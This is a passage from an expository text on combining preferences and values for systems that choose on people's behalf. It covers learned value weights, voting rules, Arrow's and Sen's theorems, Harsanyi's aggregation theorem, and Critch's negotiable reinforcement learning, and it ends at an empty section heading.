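The lowest Roadworld figure came from a driver with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The software learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights lead to the same routes, apart from ties, but wrongly suggest that the driver cares about sustainability. Roads with low fuel consumption also tend to be fast, so the software cannot distinguish a preference for one from a preference for the other.

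Different weights can fit the same choices even without such a correlation. In the route example, a driver takes the motorway whenever the weight on efficiency is less than $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$ times the weight on sustainability, so one trip cannot show whether the ratio is 2 or 0. Some differences between functions never affect choices. Weights of (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) always give the same ranking, as does any increasing function of the total. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a value system as the ranking itself, so all these functions represent the same value system. Weights that rank some routes differently represent different value systems, even if they agree on the best routes.

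The test conditions favoured the method because the agents did use weighted sums and, in the second stage, the software received their exact action probabilities instead of a limited sample of behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on real sequences of decisions. They also acknowledge that fixed weights cannot describe a driver who usually prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. They suggest learning separate weights for different contexts, which would keep the weights readable but require the software to identify the boundaries between contexts.

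## Combining the rankings of several agents

Suppose the town asks residents to rank the three plans for the park but not to say how strongly they prefer one to another. Anna ranks cameras first, then lighting, then no surveillance. Ben ranks lighting first, then no surveillance, then cameras. Clara, who watches the stars from the park and wants it dark, ranks no surveillance first, then cameras, then lighting.

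The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the early 1950s shaped modern social choice theory, had a principled reason for using so little information. He thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains his point that even if we could measure how strongly Anna and Ben feel, nothing would settle how strong Anna's preference must be to outweigh Ben's opposite preference.

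### The Condorcet cycle

Majority comparison, the obvious way to combine rankings, puts one state above another if more agents prefer it. Anna and Clara prefer cameras to lighting, Anna and Ben prefer lighting to no surveillance, and Ben and Clara prefer no surveillance to cameras. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each resident's own ranking is consistent. No plan is best by this method, because for each one, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that majority preferences can form such cycles.

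Software that compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third will still choose one, but its choice depends on which two it compares first. If it starts with cameras and lighting, it ends with no surveillance. If it starts with lighting and no surveillance, it ends with cameras, and if it starts with no surveillance and cameras, it ends with lighting. Whoever sets the order of comparisons can therefore pick the plan. If the software kept reviewing its decision, it would put up lamps, replace them with cameras, take the cameras down and start again.

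If three people each rank three plans at random, without ties, a cycle occurs 1 time in 18. Political scientists have found that cycles are fairly rare in real elections.

### Majority comparison, Borda and Kemeny

Now suppose eleven residents vote, and each shares the ranking of Anna, Ben or Clara.

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Anna's ranking) | Cameras | Lighting | No surveillance |
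| 4 (Ben's ranking) | Lighting | No surveillance | Cameras |
| 2 (Clara's ranking) | No surveillance | Cameras | Lighting |

Majority comparison gives a cycle again. Cameras beat lighting by 7 to 4, lighting beats no surveillance by 9 to 2, and no surveillance beats cameras by 6 to 5.

The *Borda count* gives each state points for its position in each ranking. With three states, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Lighting wins with $4 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 = 13$ points, ahead of cameras with $5 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 12$ and no surveillance with $2 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 8$.

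*Kemeny's rule* scores every possible ranking of the states. For each pair of states, it counts the residents who agree with the ranking's order, then adds up these counts. The ranking with the highest total wins. Anna's ranking scores $7 + 9 + 5 = 21$, Ben's scores 19, and the Borda ranking (lighting, cameras, no surveillance) scores 18. Anna's ranking has the highest total, so cameras win. Her ranking goes against only the narrowest of the three majorities, the 6 to 5 for no surveillance over cameras.

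If one state beats every other in pairwise majority votes, Kemeny's rule always puts it first, but the Borda count may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats each rival, including B by 11 to 10, but B has 44 Borda points to C's 38, partly because all 21 voters prefer B to D. Condorcet would elect C because it wins every contest, while Jean-Charles de Borda would elect B because it wins by larger margins. Philosophers and political scientists still disagree about who was right.

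Peyton Young found a statistical argument for Kemeny's rule. If there is one correct ranking and each voter perceives it with random errors of a certain kind, Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to be correct. This argument applies better to experts estimating the same thing than to Anna, Ben and Clara, who simply want different parks. Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute. Ten states have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and no known algorithm is fast for every large set of states, even with four voters.

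### Arrow's theorem

Arrow did not study rules one at a time. He listed properties that a rule might need and asked which rules have all of them. Take a finite set of agents and at least three states. A *profile* is a list with one weak order of the states for each agent, and an aggregation function $F$ turns each profile into a group preference. Arrow's conditions, in their modern form, are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** $F$ accepts every possible profile. Three states have 13 weak orders, so three agents have $13^3 = 2{,}197$ profiles. A designer who has to build a system before learning what its users want needs this condition, or something close to it.
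- **Ordering:** The output is always complete and transitive. A system can then compare any two futures it could bring about, and its choice does not depend on the order in which it considers them.
- **Unanimity:** If every agent strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, so does the group. A system that follows the group ranking never brings about one future when it could have brought about another that everybody prefers.
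- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends on agents' preferences only through how each agent ranks $x$ and $y$. A system can then compare two futures without asking people about all the others.
- **No dictator:** There is no agent whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the other agents prefer. A system with a dictator serves one person, and other people's preferences can matter only when that person is indifferent.

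Arrow proved that no $F$ satisfies all five. In other words, every function that satisfies the first four has a dictator.

Independence prevents $F$ from using preferences about other states when it ranks $x$ and $y$, but it allows $F$ to use facts about $x$ and $y$ besides preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, $F$ can rank taking money from rich Peter to help poor Paul above making no transfer, and reverse that ranking when Peter is the poor one, even though Peter objects to the transfer and Paul approves of it in both cases. The theorem therefore also covers systems that use equality or rights alongside preferences.

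### Proof through decisive groups

A group $D$ is *decisive* for $x$ over $y$ if $F$ ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever all members of $D$ prefer $x$ to $y$. It is *almost decisive* if $F$ ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever all members of $D$ prefer $x$ to $y$ and everyone outside $D$ prefers $y$ to $x$. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the first concept to Arrow and the second to the economist Amartya Sen. Assume that $F$ satisfies the first four conditions.

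**Step 1. A group that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair.** Suppose $D$ is almost decisive for $x$ over $y$, and let $z$ be a third state. Take any profile in which all members of $D$ prefer $x$ to $z$. Without changing how anyone ranks $x$ against $z$, move $y$ so that members of $D$ rank $x$ above $y$ above $z$, and everyone else ranks $y$ above both $x$ and $z$. Then $F$ ranks $x$ above $y$ because $D$ is almost decisive for $x$ over $y$, and it ranks $y$ above $z$ by unanimity, so by transitivity it ranks $x$ above $z$. By independence, moving $y$ does not change how $F$ ranks $x$ against $z$, so $F$ also ranks $x$ above $z$ in the original profile. Hence $D$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$.

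A similar argument shows that $D$ is decisive for $z$ over $y$. In a profile where $D$ prefers $z$ to $y$, we move $x$ between them for members of $D$ and below both for everyone else. Repeating the two arguments covers every pair of states.

**Step 2: a decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group.** Split the group into two parts. Let the first part rank the park plans as Anna does and the second as Clara does, and let everyone outside the group rank them as Ben does. The whole group prefers cameras to lighting, so $F$ ranks cameras above lighting. There are two cases:

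- $F$ ranks cameras above no surveillance. Only the first part has that preference, and everyone else has the opposite one. By independence, the result is the same in every profile with this pattern, so the first part is almost decisive for this pair. By step 1, it is decisive for every pair.
- $F$ ranks no surveillance at least as high as cameras, and therefore above lighting. Only the second part prefers no surveillance to lighting, so by the same reasoning the second part is decisive for every pair.

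**Step 3. One agent is a dictator.** By unanimity, the group of all agents is decisive. Repeating step 2 shrinks this group to a single agent. That agent is decisive for every pair of states and is therefore a dictator by definition.

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls step 1 "field expansion" and step 2 "group contraction". Step 1 needs at least three states, since with only two, majority comparison satisfies all five conditions. Step 3 needs a finite number of agents, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out, because an infinite group could keep shrinking without ever reaching a single member.

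Step 2 uses the profile that produced the Condorcet cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) makes the connection exact by proving that any rule satisfying the other conditions must violate transitivity.

### Ways out and what they cost

**Restricting preferences to a single dimension.** Suppose the plans differ only in the amount of surveillance. Each resident has a favourite amount and likes a plan less the further it is from that amount in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority comparison always gives a weak order. The plan ranked first is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are ordered by amount of surveillance.

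Clara's ranking breaks this pattern, because she also cares about darkness and puts the middle plan last. Reordering the plans does not help, because the Condorcet profile is not single-peaked on any ordering of the options (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Whichever plan is in the middle, one of the three residents ranks it last. Futures usually differ in more than one respect, so a system can rarely count on single-peaked preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, but a designer cannot guarantee that it will.

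The Borda count and Kemeny's rule **give up independence**. Suppose two of the four residents who share Ben's ranking come to prefer cameras to no surveillance but still rank lighting first. Cameras rise from 12 Borda points to 14 and overtake lighting, which still has 13. The group's ranking of cameras and lighting has reversed, even though nobody has changed how they rank one against the other.

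The choice can also depend on who draws up the list of options. If the list contains only cameras and lighting, cameras win by 7 to 4. Adding a third option, no surveillance, makes lighting the Borda winner, even though the new option comes last. Software that generates its own plans could change its choice by considering one more plan that it then rejects. Rules that violate independence also tend to encourage agents to misreport their rankings strategically.

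But independence excludes some information that seems relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would require the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore how voters ranked either of them against a third candidate, Ralph Nader. The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that independence also excludes information needed to judge fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how they rank the present state against one in which they swap baskets. A rule that satisfies independence cannot use those rankings when it compares the present state with some third distribution. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition that also allows a rule to consider which options each person finds equally good.

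**Accepting an incomplete or non-transitive output.** A system could rank one future above another only when everyone agrees. In the park example, this leaves all three plans unranked. The town cannot avoid the choice by waiting, because leaving the park as it is means choosing no surveillance.

A less drastic option is to require a complete output with transitive strict preferences, but let ties be intransitive. Two states could then both tie with a third without tying with each other. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule creates an oligarchy if it meets all of Arrow's conditions apart from the ban on dictators. The output ranks one state above another whenever all the oligarchs prefer it, and never reverses any oligarch's strict preference. An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. If every agent is an oligarch, two states tie whenever any two agents have opposite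 strict preferences between them.

**Choosing by lottery.** Software could draw one resident at random and follow that person's ranking. This always gives a weak order, respects unanimity and gives everyone the same chance of being drawn. The draw has to select one person's whole ranking, since separate draws for each pair of plans could produce a cycle. With the eleven residents, the option of no surveillance has a 2 in 11 chance of being chosen, although nine residents prefer lighting to it. A compromise that everybody ranks second can never win. A lottery may be fair for a choice that recurs often, but if the choice is irreversible, one randomly selected person decides permanently for everyone.

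**Adding information about strength.** People could grade the plans instead of ranking them. Suppose the grades are excellent, good, acceptable and bad.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Excellent | Bad | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Lighting | Good | Excellent | Bad | Good |
| No surveillance | Bad | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

These grades match the rankings that produced the cycle, but lighting has the highest median grade, so it wins. With an odd number of people (at least three), ranking states by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had not covered grading.

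Combining grades only works if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If Anna calls almost everything good and Clara almost nothing, comparing their grades is misleading. When such standards can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Sen proved that even cardinal utilities do not avoid the impossibility unless we can compare them between people, so preference degrees from −1 to 1 do not avoid it without such comparisons either.

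### One agent's values as voters

Arrow's theorem applies to any list of rankings, so the "voters" can also be one agent's values. Suppose Anna ranks the park plans by security, privacy and cost, and a rule combines only these three rankings. If the rule satisfies the first four conditions, one value is a dictator. The other values can affect the ranking only between plans that tie on that value, much as under strict priority. A weighted sum avoids this because it uses numerical scores, which contain more information than rankings.

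Kenneth May used the same analogy in 1954 to explain why people's choices between pairs of options sometimes form cycles. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria is in effect holding a majority vote among the criteria.

The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that the theorem does not apply to moral values. A person can change their mind about how to rank some states, but a moral criterion can rank them in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral reasons does not need an unrestricted domain. This is a good reply for one agent whose interpretations of its values are fixed. It helps less if a designer wants one rule for many users who interpret the values differently, because the rule then has to handle many profiles.

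### The liberal paradox

Unanimity can also conflict with personal freedom. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) illustrates this with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it but would prefer that Prude had to.

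| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If each person may decide what they read, the group must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", because Lewd prefers it, and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", because Prude prefers it. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by unanimity the group does too. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever state we choose, the group ranks another above it.

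Sen's general result is that no rule can avoid cycles if it accepts every profile, respects unanimity and gives at least two agents a minimal personal sphere, meaning that each can settle the ranking of at least one pair of states. The result does not use independence, so dropping that condition does not help.

Lecture slides with the same title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), give a version in which each agent needs control in only one direction. Suppose the first agent can put $x$ above $y$ in the group ranking, the second can put $z$ above $w$, and the four states are all different. If the first agent prefers $x$ to $y$, the second prefers $z$ to $w$, and everyone prefers $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$, then the group prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, $z$ to $w$, and $w$ to $x$, which is a cycle.

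One reply is that people can agree to give up a right. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer that outcome to the one in which Lewd reads it. Gibbard proposed a weaker version of the liberal condition that allows such agreements and is consistent with unanimity. But somebody would have to check that Prude reads the book, and checking would intrude on his private life.

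Another reply focuses on the preferences that produce the paradox. Julian Blau showed that these must include "nosy" preferences, which concern other people's private choices. Sen hoped that people would come to respect each other's choices, and also suggested that unanimity should not always prevail. A system could follow this last suggestion by ignoring nosy preferences when it checks for unanimity, but it would then have to decide which preferences are nosy. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom faces a version of the same paradox and cannot easily escape it by restricting the preferences that a rule must accept.

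Robert Nozick argued that rights don't belong in the group ranking. In his view, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and social choice applies only to what remains. Software could easily implement this by letting each user decide personal matters and then ranking only the futures compatible with those decisions. In Sen's example, Lewd would then read the book, although both he and Prude would prefer that Prude read it.

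## Combining strengths of preference across agents

Suppose Anna gives the cameras in the park an overall preference degree of 0.3 and Ben gives them −0.2. The sum is 0.1, so the group favours the cameras. If Ben had expressed the same feelings in a unit half as large, his score would be −0.4 and the sum would be −0.1, so the group would oppose them. Ben's preferences determine at most the ratios between his own scores, so they can't settle how large his unit should be relative to Anna's.

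Sen extended Arrow's theorem to cardinal utilities. The extension assumes that we lose no information if we multiply each agent's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, choosing different numbers for different agents (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Independence requires the group's ranking of two states, $x$ and $y$, to depend only on the agents' utilities for those two states. But rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. If Ben's utilities are 0.2 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, we can multiply by 4, add 0.1 and get 0.9 and 0.1. The rule can therefore use only the order of each agent's utilities, which a ranking already gives, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

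### The sum, the worst-off rule and the Nash product

To escape the theorem in this way, we have to relate one agent's numbers to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of comparison. An example of a *unit comparison* is that Anna gains twice as much from one change as Ben loses from another. An example of a *level comparison* is that Anna is better off in one state than Ben is in another. A *zero comparison* places an agent above or below some fixed point, such as a life that is neither good nor bad.

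Suppose the town can spend its park budget on a playground, a pond or benches. Anna and Ben score each option by how much better it is for them than leaving the money unspent.

| | Anna | Ben | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Pond | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Benches | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The sum picks the playground. The worst-off rule, also called maximin, ranks states by their lowest score and picks the benches. The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline and picks the pond. We can see which comparisons each rule relies on by changing the scales and checking whether the choice changes.

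| | Ben's scores × 3 | Ben's scores + 10 | Square root of every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Benches | Playground | Pond |
| Worst-off rule | Pond | Playground | Benches |
| Nash product | Pond | Playground | Pond |

Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores raises every option's sum by 10, so it cannot change which option has the highest sum, but tripling his scores can. Summing therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. Both changes can affect the result of the worst-off rule, because either can change whether Ben is worse off than Anna. Applying the same increasing transformation, such as the square root, to everyone's scores does not affect the result, so the rule requires comparable levels but no information about the size of differences.

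Tripling Ben's scores triples every Nash product, so the ranking of options stays the same. The rule therefore needs no common unit, but each agent must have a meaningful baseline. The product stops making sense if someone falls below their baseline, because two losses multiply to a positive number, so in practice the rule lets anyone veto a change that would leave them worse off than their baseline. If the baseline were the park as it is, Ben could veto the cameras, which Anna favours and he opposes.

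The baseline also affects who gets what. Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores means that leaving the money unspent would be much worse for him than we had thought, and the product is then highest for the playground, his least favourite of the three. People with more to lose from a failure to agree do worse under this rule. The rule also violates Arrow's independence condition unless we treat the baseline as fixed in advance, because its ranking of the pond and the benches depends on the baseline, which is a further state.

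*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) examines the once popular claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare, and concludes that it is false on a narrow reading but defensible on a broader one. The Nash product fits that conclusion fairly well. It doesn't require comparing units of welfare across people, but anyone who uses it has still decided that equal percentage gains over the baseline count equally.

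Each rule has an obvious cost. The sum is indifferent to who gets the benefits. The worst-off rule would give up any gain to Anna, however large, for a tiny gain to Ben if he is the worse off of the two. It also treats two states as equal when their worst-off members are equally well off, even if everyone else is better off in one of them. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and so on upwards. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also describe a family of rules between the sum and the worst-off rule, which rank states by

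$$-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s utility. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the sum, and as $\gamma$ grows, it approaches that of the worst-off rule. With the scores in the first table, $\gamma = 0.1$ selects the playground, 0.3 the pond and 1 the benches. Somebody has to choose $\gamma$, and that choice is a judgement about inequality.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when we can compare both levels and differences of utility across agents, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

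### What a range from −1 to 1 assumes

Preference degrees run from −1 to 1 for every agent, but this shared range doesn't make them comparable across agents, because it only limits which numbers each agent can use. Anna might use 0.3 for changes that matter a great deal to her, while Ben uses it for trivial ones.

A designer could go further and rescale each agent's scores so that the difference between their worst and best states is 1. This creates a common unit by assuming that this difference matters equally to everyone. Someone who finds all the plans for the park almost equally good then has as much influence as someone who will be afraid to leave the house under one of them.

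The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar proposal, which treats people as equally well off when each gets what they most prefer. This makes comparisons possible but raises a problem of fairness, because some people's favourite outcomes cost far more than others'. It isn't obvious that a modest person who is content with cheap food is as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar and has it.

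Stretching also makes the result depend on the list of states. Suppose Anna scores a change at 0.3 and Ben scores it at −0.4, so the sum is −0.1. The designer then adds a state that Ben finds terrible, doubling the distance between his best and worst. All his scores must be halved to fit the range, so his −0.4 becomes −0.2 and the sum becomes +0.1. The sum now favors a change Ben opposes, only because the designer added a much worse state to the list.

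Finally, we cannot tell from degrees whether Anna or Ben is worse off. The worst-off rule needs grades of states, as it does for the values of a single agent, but here the grades must also be comparable across people.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the rule of summing agents' strengths of preference without assuming that they should be added. He started from conditions about lotteries, in which each state has a given probability and everyone uses the same probabilities.

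- **Rational agents:** Each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible states weighted by their probabilities.
- **A rational planner:** Whoever or whatever chooses for the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- **Pareto indifference:** If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

The theorem says that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant:

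$$u_0 = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c.$$

Danan et al. point out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that these conditions allow weights of any sign. To exclude negative weights, we also need the planner to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every agent does.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people by comparing simple lotteries. Let $W(a,b)$ be the planner's utility for a state in which Anna's utility is $a$ and Ben's is $b$. We can choose the scales so that all the utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $W(0,0) = 0$.

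1. One lottery tosses a coin between $(a,b)$ and $(0,0)$. Another tosses it between $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$. In both, Anna has an even chance of $a$ or 0, and Ben has an even chance of $b$ or 0. Both are indifferent, so the planner must be too. Therefore $\tfrac12 W(a,b) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b)$, and so $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$.
2. Anna is indifferent between $(a,0)$ for certain and a lottery that gives $(1,0)$ with probability $a$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise. Ben gets 0 either way. The planner must be indifferent as well, so $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$. In the same way, $W(0,b) = b\,W(0,1)$.
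3. Putting these together, $W(a,b) = w_A a + w_B b$, where $w_A = W(1,0)$ and $w_B = W(0,1)$.

The sketch assumes that all the necessary combinations of utilities are possible. Other proofs avoid this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

The theorem rules out the worst-off rule for a planner of this kind. Suppose the planner can either toss a coin between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ or choose $(0.4,0.4)$ for certain. Both agents prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The worst-off rule scores each state by the lower of the two utilities, so the coin toss scores 0, the certain option scores 0.4, and the planner chooses the certain option against both agents' preferences.

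But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we halve Ben's unit, which doubles his scores, we can halve his weight and the planner's choices stay the same. The theorem lets us write the missing comparison between Anna and Ben as $w_A/w_B$, but we still have to make that comparison ourselves. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial planner must act as if it had made such comparisons, even if it lacked the facts to make them objectively. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights on a shared scale by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying that principle already requires us to compare levels of well-being between people.

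### Diamond's objection and the Sen–Weymark objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the theorem leaves no room for fair procedures. Suppose Anna and Ben are competing for one place on a course, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. With equal weights, giving the place to Anna, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin all score 1. The planner must therefore be indifferent among the three, but many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism from Diamond through Sen (1970) and notes that Harsanyi responded in 1975.

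The objection is to the assumption that the planner maximises expected utility, and specifically to the axiom that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the lottery equally good. One reply is that the outcomes are not the same, because Ben may mind being passed over without a chance more than losing a fair toss. If being passed over is worth −0.2 to him and losing the toss is worth 0, giving Anna the place outright scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1, so the sum favours the toss without any change to the theorem. This reply works only if unfairness is bad for somebody, since a planner who prefers the toss when every agent is indifferent violates Pareto indifference.

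Another reply concerns what the planner does after the coin comes up for Anna. If giving her the place outright was worse than tossing, it still seems worse than tossing again, so the planner never hands over the place. The natural solution is to take into account that Ben has already had his chance. Either way, the description of the state has to include how the decision was made.

*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) examines a different problem, raised by Sen and the economist John Weymark. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent how people rank lotteries. The theorem does not connect these numbers to how well off people are, so it cannot show that we should maximise the sum of well-being.

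Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities sum to 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other 0, their utilities sum to 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both states, but Harsanyi's planner prefers the equal one because its sum of utilities is higher. The planner therefore gives priority to the worse off, which classical utilitarianism does not do, while still meeting all of Harsanyi's conditions.

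Defenders concede that the theorem needs a further premise, but they point out that it still links aversion to inequality with aversion to risk, which seem like separate matters. A person whose utility is the square root of well-being also prefers 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Given the theorem and impartiality, a planner is exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as individuals are to risk in it. Getting utilitarianism requires adding that people's good is risk-neutral, so that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is as good as keeping it. The philosopher John Broome finds this risk-neutrality implausible at first sight.

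Broome and Greaves have also offered a way to accept it. We may have no prior idea what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice another, just as a box "twice the size" of another could have sides twice as long or twice the volume. If so, we can let lotteries define the amounts. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) try instead to give Sen a fully formal answer by strengthening the theorem's assumptions.

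I think the objection is more serious for preference degrees than for philosophy in general, because there are several ways to elicit a degree. A designer could use gambles, or ask people to compare one change with another, as Suppes and Winet did with household appliances. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the numbers from gambles, but if the two methods disagree, it gives no reason to add the numbers from comparisons.

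### When agents disagree about the future

Harsanyi's conditions require everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben share a cake, and that Anna gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.1. They can halve the cake today or bet it on the weather, with Anna getting the cake if it rains and Ben getting it if it doesn't. Settling the bet wastes 5% of the cake. If each values cake in proportion to the amount, each expects $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ of a cake from the bet, compared with 0.5 from halving it, so both prefer to bet.

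A planner who weighs the two agents equally and gives rain a probability of 0.5 refuses the bet. It expects the bet to give each agent 0.475 of a cake, a total of 0.95, compared with 1 from halving the cake. The planner would refuse whatever its forecast, because the bet's total is 0.95 whether or not it rains. It must therefore either overrule a preference both agents share or waste 0.05 of the cake.

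In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2015) argues that overruling a unanimous preference can be legitimate. He imagines a poor country in which everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end the old way of life. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*: people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that a planner's reasons should come from the people's reasons. Since those conflict here, the agreement does not oblige anyone to build the bridge or to leave it unbuilt.

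The cake bet has the same structure. Anna wants the outcome in which she gets the cake and thinks rain is likely, while Ben wants the opposite outcome and thinks rain is unlikely. Both favour the bet because their disagreement about rain offsets their disagreement about who should get the cake. Such cases are common enough to produce a general impossibility result. If agents differ in both beliefs and utilities, then under some technical conditions a planner who maximises expected utility and respects unanimous strict preferences must copy one agent's probabilities or one agent's utilities. If the planner must also respect unanimous indifference, no such planner exists.

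Respecting unanimity only where the agents agree on both probabilities and utilities removes the impossibility, but Mongin shows that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose an urn contains 5 white balls and 95 black ones. Anna and Ben each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and a planner asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even (0 or 2). Someone who drew a white ball gives an even total a probability of 0.05, because the other person would have to have drawn white too. Someone who drew a black ball gives it a probability of 0.95. If both answer "unlikely", both must have drawn a white ball, so the total is certainly even and the planner should conclude the opposite of what they both believe. The problem disappears if Anna and Ben hear each other's answers and revise their own, so a system that combines people's forecasts needs information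 about the evidence behind them.

### Priority for accurate predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps unanimity and gives up fixed weights. It considers two players whose beliefs differ even though each knows what the other believes. They choose a policy for a machine that will act for both of them, and they want one that is Pareto optimal when each player judges it by their own beliefs.

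If the machine can randomise between policies at the start, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, with each expectation based on that player's own beliefs. We can split this sum according to what the machine might observe:

$$\sum_o \Big( w_1 P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o] \Big).$$

Here $P_1(o)$ is the probability that the first player assigned to observation $o$ in advance, and $\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o]$ is that player's expected utility given $o$. Because the machine can choose a separate response to each observation, it should act after observing $o$ as if the weights were $w_1P_1(o)$ and $w_2P_2(o)$. If Anna and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, Anna's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Ben's becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Anna's weight is now nine times Ben's, so the machine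 gives her the cake.

Critch's example is a bet on whether a robot's camera will show a cake with a red or a green tint. Half a cake is worth 20 to each player and a whole cake is worth 30. Each player expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from halving the cake. Critch proves that at least one player always expects less from a machine with fixed weights than from the bet. When the players share beliefs, the weights don't change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

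The shift in priority can be drastic. If Anna and Ben make the same forecasts every day, both consider each day's weather independent, and it rains ten days in a row, the ratio of Anna's weight to Ben's reaches $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The machine then gives Ben's interests almost no weight because he was wrong about the weather. Ben accepted this possibility in advance only because he was confident that Anna would be the one to lose priority.

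Mongin and Critch disagree about whether that acceptance is enough. It is hard to see why a machine should refuse a private bet between two people who know each other's views. But a public system often has better information than the people it serves. If it already has a good forecast, that forecast shows that the bet will waste cake and that one player is agreeing by mistake. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) makes the related point that bargains based on people's own beliefs are socially suboptimal when the system choosing for them is better informed, which is a reason to try to bring the beliefs together first.

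Critch acknowledges that assuming settled, mutually known beliefs is unrealistic. If Ben has evidence that Anna lacks, she may prefer to trade some of her control over the machine for that evidence. Pareto optimality also does not determine the starting weights, and a machine that serves only one player satisfies it.

### When agents discount the future differently

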